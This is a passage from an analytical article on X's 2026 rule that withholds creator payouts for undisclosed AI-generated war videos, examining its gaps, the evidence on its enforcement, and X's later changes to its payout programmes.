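Bier wrote that X would learn of violations from "any post with a Community Note", without saying whether that included notes that users had proposed but X hadn't displayed. Silverman and Mantzarlis presume that X won't penalise anyone over those, which seems right, since any enrolled contributor could otherwise get a rival suspended by writing a note. Bier also didn't say whether a disclosure must appear in the video itself or can appear only in the text of the post. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Finally Tries to Stop the Epidemic* raises this question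 and points out that some impersonators already choose names so long that the word "parody" shows up only on their profile page.

### What the rule left out

The rule applied only to videos of armed conflict posted by accounts in the payment programme. Someone who posted a fake video from an account outside the programme did not break it.

The rule also didn't cover still images, even those with clear signs of being AI-generated. Gizmodo describes one that supposedly showed an American pilot, shot down over Kuwait, facing a local man with a pipe. It carried Google's SynthID watermark, and some of the people in it were missing fingers.

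The rule also did not cover genuine footage with a false caption. Iranian drones hit the US embassy in Saudi Arabia on Monday 2 March, and a video supposedly showing the building in flames then went viral. The video had been on YouTube since at least 6 February, more than three weeks before the war. Fox News host Bret Baier shared it and later deleted his post. Another clip, of smoke pouring from a supposed CIA headquarters in Dubai, dated from 2015.

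Video game footage was another gap. A clip from a game, captioned as an Iranian plane attacking an American ship, had more than seven million views. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, shared it and later deleted his post. 404 Media notes that the same three clips from the military simulator Arma 3 had turned up at the start of every new conflict for a decade, and that Pakistan's government once posted footage from the game.

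Limiting the rule to AI videos is defensible because a narrow rule is easier to apply consistently. Metadata or a watermark can sometimes show that AI made a video, whereas deciding that a real video has a misleading caption requires finding out where and when someone filmed it. But viewers don't care about this distinction, and someone who wanted views could switch from AI-generated missile videos to old footage of real missiles without losing a payout under the rule.

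### Cutting the pay and leaving the posts up

Bier's rule suspended people who posted fakes from X's payment programme but left the videos online, where a false report of a missile strike could still mislead viewers. 404 Media criticised X for relying on its users to police the site and for imposing no penalty beyond the suspension.

Sarah Rogers, a senior official at the US State Department, called the rule "a great complement" to Community Notes, which she said already reduced the reach of inaccurate posts and therefore the money they earned. Silverman and Mantzarlis found her praise hypocritical, since she had played a role in restricting US travel for five people who research disinformation or help regulate platforms. Musk, too, had repeatedly attacked this kind of intervention as censorship. Silverman and Mantzarlis still thought the rule was a step in the right direction.

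X has no obligation to pay anyone for a post, so withholding payment is a much smaller interference than deleting the post. Mistakes also do less harm. If X withholds payment for a real video because it takes it for a fake, the person who filmed it loses some income, but the public can still see evidence that might have disappeared if X had removed the post.

A payout rule does little to deter people who post for reasons other than payouts. Gizmodo gives the examples of people who want to sway public opinion, move betting markets or simply cause trouble. A visible Community Note might still embarrass them.

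### Did the network prompt the rule?

Kanchwala wrote that the discovery of the 31 accounts prompted the change. ThePrint attributed it more broadly in its headline to a deluge of fake videos from Pakistan, but the article itself describes a deluge across the platform.

Bier posted about the rule first and the network hours later, which counts against Kanchwala's version but doesn't rule it out. If X found the man on Monday night, it would have had to agree on a new policy overnight. The Express Tribune confuses the order slightly by giving Monday as the date of a line from Bier's Tuesday announcement, a promise to "continue to refine" X's policies.

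The rule's content is better evidence of whether X wrote it in response to this network. If X had, the rule would presumably address stolen accounts or sudden username changes. It mentions neither and is aimed at creators X was already paying.

X had plenty of other reasons to act that weekend. Social Media Today links the rule to a Wired report on the amount of war misinformation on X. Silverman and Mantzarlis suggest, perhaps half-jokingly, that Cardone's refusal to label his video was the cause. The network was probably one example among many, and Bier then used it to show why the rule was needed.

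### Why a thief has less to lose

The rule puts at risk income that a creator expects to keep earning. Someone using a stolen account can't expect to keep it for long, because X can suspend it for the hacking alone. The rule would stop the real owner's payouts if the owner was in the payment programme, and otherwise there would be no payouts to stop.

If X counts offences per account, a man with 31 accounts could also commit one offence on each before any account had a second. X could prevent this by counting offences per person, and Bier did write that "users" would lose their payouts. But X would need to know that the same person ran the accounts, and if it knew that, it would have better reasons to shut them down.

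The rule also didn't prevent what seems the most likely plan, to grow the accounts first and arrange payment later. An account outside the programme could use unlabelled fakes to collect the five million impressions it needed, then start labelling them once X had accepted it. X might have considered the old posts when the account applied, but the rule didn't require that.

Labelling the videos as AI-generated might not have reduced their views much, since the "News Now" video of Tel Aviv went viral with its AI label. But one post isn't enough to measure the label's effect on views.

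The rule probably wouldn't have deterred the man in Pakistan, at least not directly, because he already faced bigger obstacles to getting paid there. But it might have lowered the price of such accounts, if he was planning to sell them to people who wanted to earn money from war videos.

### What happened in March and April

Daily Sabah's *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy* (2026) reports that twelve days after the rule took effect, AFP found little sign that it was working. Its fact-checkers, in countries from Brazil to India, were still finding a stream of AI fakes, many from accounts with blue checks. The videos included scenes of a tearful American soldier in a bombed embassy and a wrecked US Navy fleet.

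Joe Bodnar, a researcher at ISD, told AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded with AI-generated content about the war" and that creators didn't seem to have been deterred. He pointed to a blue-check account's AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel, which had more views than Bier's announcement of the crackdown.

X didn't respond when AFP asked how many accounts had lost payouts since the announcement. That number would have been the simplest evidence of enforcement, and X would probably have shared it if it were impressive, though the company often ignores journalists' questions. X also didn't answer Gizmodo's questions about the rule.

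Bodnar watches these accounts for a living, so his impression deserves some weight, but he gave no count from before and after the rule. The war was also still going on, and the number of fakes might have risen even further without the rule. If X kept to its fortnightly schedule, the first payday under the rule came on 13 March, only two days before AFP's story appeared, so some creators who had lost their payouts may not have noticed yet.

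One of AFP's examples is weak evidence that X failed to enforce Bier's rule. AFP reports that a premium account ignored his request to label a video of the Burj Khalifa in flames, and that the post stayed online and drew more than two million views. This is almost certainly Cardone's post, which seems to have appeared before the rule did. The rule also never required anyone to take a video down, so a fake could stay on X even if the rule were fully enforced. Outsiders can't see whether X has stopped paying the person who posted it.

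ISD published more systematic evidence in April. It took the unlabelled AI videos from BRICS4CLICKS as a sign that X was enforcing its rule inconsistently. That may well be right, but the study doesn't show that the accounts were in the payment programme, and its monitoring began on 28 February, three days before the rule.

During the month ISD monitored the two networks, X suspended accounts from both, but others took their place and each network stayed at roughly 20 accounts. ISD's analysts also kept seeing influential accounts outside the two networks that regularly posted AI-made war content. The suspensions may have lost the operators some followers and made more work for them, but they didn't shut down either network in that time.

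Weak detection would explain much of this. AFP cites a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which found that more than 90 percent of Community Notes never appear on X. Mantzarlis told the agency that X was unlikely to achieve both "high precision and high recall" with this policy. High precision would mean that nearly everyone X penalised had broken the rule, and high recall that X caught nearly everyone who broke it. Waiting for a visible note protects innocent creators but misses most offenders, while acting on every proposed note would catch most offenders but also penalise innocent creators.

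Outsiders could test the rule better than anyone seems to have so far. Community Notes data is public, so a researcher could count notes on AI-generated war videos and AI-generated war images before and after 3 March. The rule covered only the videos. If notes on videos became rarer while notes on images didn't, that would be decent evidence that the rule had worked, although some creators might have switched to images.

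A fall in the number of fake videos would be weaker evidence that X's changes worked, because it could also reflect the loss of a popular tool. Indicator reported in late March that OpenAI would shut down Sora, the video generator that fact-checkers had linked to the Tel Aviv clip. Some fakes, such as the airport video from "Iran Mil Updates", still appeared in August, though Annie Lab's check doesn't establish whether X was paying that account.

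### The change that Musk stopped

On 24 March, Bier announced that from 26 March X would give extra weight to impressions from a creator's home region when it calculated payouts. The change might have hurt this kind of business more. Engadget's *X is changing its revenue-sharing policy* (2026) quotes Bier as hoping to "disincentivize gaming the attention of US or Japanese accounts", which belong to X's two largest national audiences.

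Its advantage was that X wouldn't have had to recognise fakes. A creator in South Asia who posted missile videos for Americans would have earned less from them whether they were real, generated or taken from a game. But Bier's wording left gaps, because neighbouring countries and people who spoke the creator's language were also meant to count. Iran borders Pakistan, and an operator who wrote in English could have claimed a very large language community.

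Under the plan, a Pakistani journalist who covered American politics accurately would have lost money along with the people posting fakes. When one user objected that some countries have hardly any people on X, Bier suggested writing about daily life there and said creators could still comment on American politics, but X wouldn't "send money overseas for that content".

Popular accounts complained, and within hours Musk wrote that X would "pause moving forward with this until further consideration". Social Media Today suspected that favouritism might have played a part, since Musk regularly talks to some of the accounts that complained. That is speculation, but the episode shows that Bier couldn't always deliver what he announced. Indicator saw a growing contrast between Bier, who seemed to want less manipulation on X, and Musk, who often reposted AI-generated material himself.

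### Copying and engagement bait

In April, X cut payments to aggregators, accounts that mostly repost other people's material. Bier wrote that X had cut their payouts "to 60%", but many reports said "by 60%". An aggregator that used to earn $100 would get $60 under Bier's wording and $40 under the reports' wording. Bier's wording should take precedence unless X corrects it.

The cut could affect fake war videos because many of them, like the Tel Aviv video, are copies. But it would reduce an aggregator's income just as much if all the clips were genuine.

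In July, X acted against engagement farming by removing nearly 4,000 accounts from its payment programme. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reports that X used Grok to find accounts that solicited engagement. This might catch posts like Verified4War's question "do you stand with Iran". Grok had done badly at telling real war footage from fake, but recognising a plea for replies is much easier. X doesn't publish how many accounts were in the programme, so outsiders can't tell whether 4,000 was a large share. The announcement shows that X can release enforcement figures, but it has released none for the war-video rule.

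### A new programme in September

X then replaced Creator Revenue Sharing, closing it to new members on 7 August and letting existing members earn until 7 September. Pavithran's *New rules revealed* reports that Allegra Jacchia, X's head of creators, called the old programme's incentives "misaligned" because some people were earning from other people's content. Social Media Today likewise described the replacement as a further attempt to curb aggregators and reposters. Neither report mentions fake war footage as a reason.

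X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, the help page for the new scheme, keeps the March rule almost unchanged. Creators who post an undisclosed AI video of an armed conflict still lose 90 days of payouts, and those who do it again are still permanently excluded. X adds that it "may adjust our policy as the armed conflict situation evolves", so it may not intend the rule to be permanent.

The page's other conditions fill some of the gaps by barring posts in any format from earning money if they contain "disinformation or misleading content" or have a helpful Community Note.

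| Post | Rule of 3 March | Terms from September |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled AI war video from a paid account | 90 days without payouts | 90 days without payouts |
| The same video from an unpaid account | Not covered | Not covered |
| Misleading AI image of the war | Not covered | Post earns nothing |
| Old or game footage passed off as new | Not covered | Post earns nothing |
| Labelled AI war video | Allowed | Allowed, but earns nothing if X considers it misleading |

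Losing the earnings from one post is a much lighter penalty than losing 90 days of payouts. If X notices that someone has passed off game footage as news, that person loses only the money from that post, at least until X decides that the account has broken its rules repeatedly. X doesn't explain on the page who judges whether a post without a note is misleading, or whether it takes back money if a note appears after it has paid the user.

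A user who collects genuine clips filmed by witnesses in Tehran and adds little to them earns nothing, because X doesn't count aggregated material as original. But a video of a missile strike generated from scratch is arguably original, so X would need other grounds to exclude it. It could use its ban on content "created or posted using automated means". Read literally, that ban could exclude every AI-generated video, but then X would hardly need a separate rule about labelling the ones that show wars.

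Existing members had to apply again from 8 September, and X wouldn't admit anyone whose payouts were paused for a violation. A 90-day suspension that began before 10 June would have ended by then, so someone X caught in the first weeks of the war could have been back in the old programme for months and still been free to apply for the new one.

X also changed the audience requirement. Pavithran gives it as five million impressions in three months, the same as before, but X's page lists 500,000 home-feed impressions from paying subscribers in 90 days. The two thresholds are equivalent for an account that gets a tenth of its views from subscribers. If subscribers made up 0.8 percent of an account's views, matching their share of X's users, the account would need 62.5 million views to qualify. The change makes it harder to qualify with a large audience that doesn't pay for X.

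Pakistan is not on the new programme's list of countries either, so the man who ran the 31 accounts still couldn't openly collect payments. Using an American identity would also have become more complicated. From 2 September, X paid creators in the United States only through its own payment service, X Money, which requires a verified phone number, according to Hutchinson's *X Money will be the only payout option for U.S. creators* (2026). X continued to pay creators elsewhere through Stripe.

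### Two changes in November

X began offering a new reward for video at the start of November. Hutchinson's *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (2026) describes cash incentives for posting videos, offered only to users X invites. The invitation requirement should keep out most anonymous war accounts, though that depends on how carefully X chooses participants.

The other change could matter more for war fakes. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 11 November that X was testing automatic detection and tagging of posts that AI may have generated. In March, X had been testing a switch that let users label their own posts, which was unlikely to help against deliberate deception. If X applies automatic tags to everyone, a hijacker couldn't avoid them by staying out of the payment programme. How easily a hijacker could avoid them in other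 ways depends on whether X relies on metadata, which a screen recording removes, or on software that examines the picture itself.
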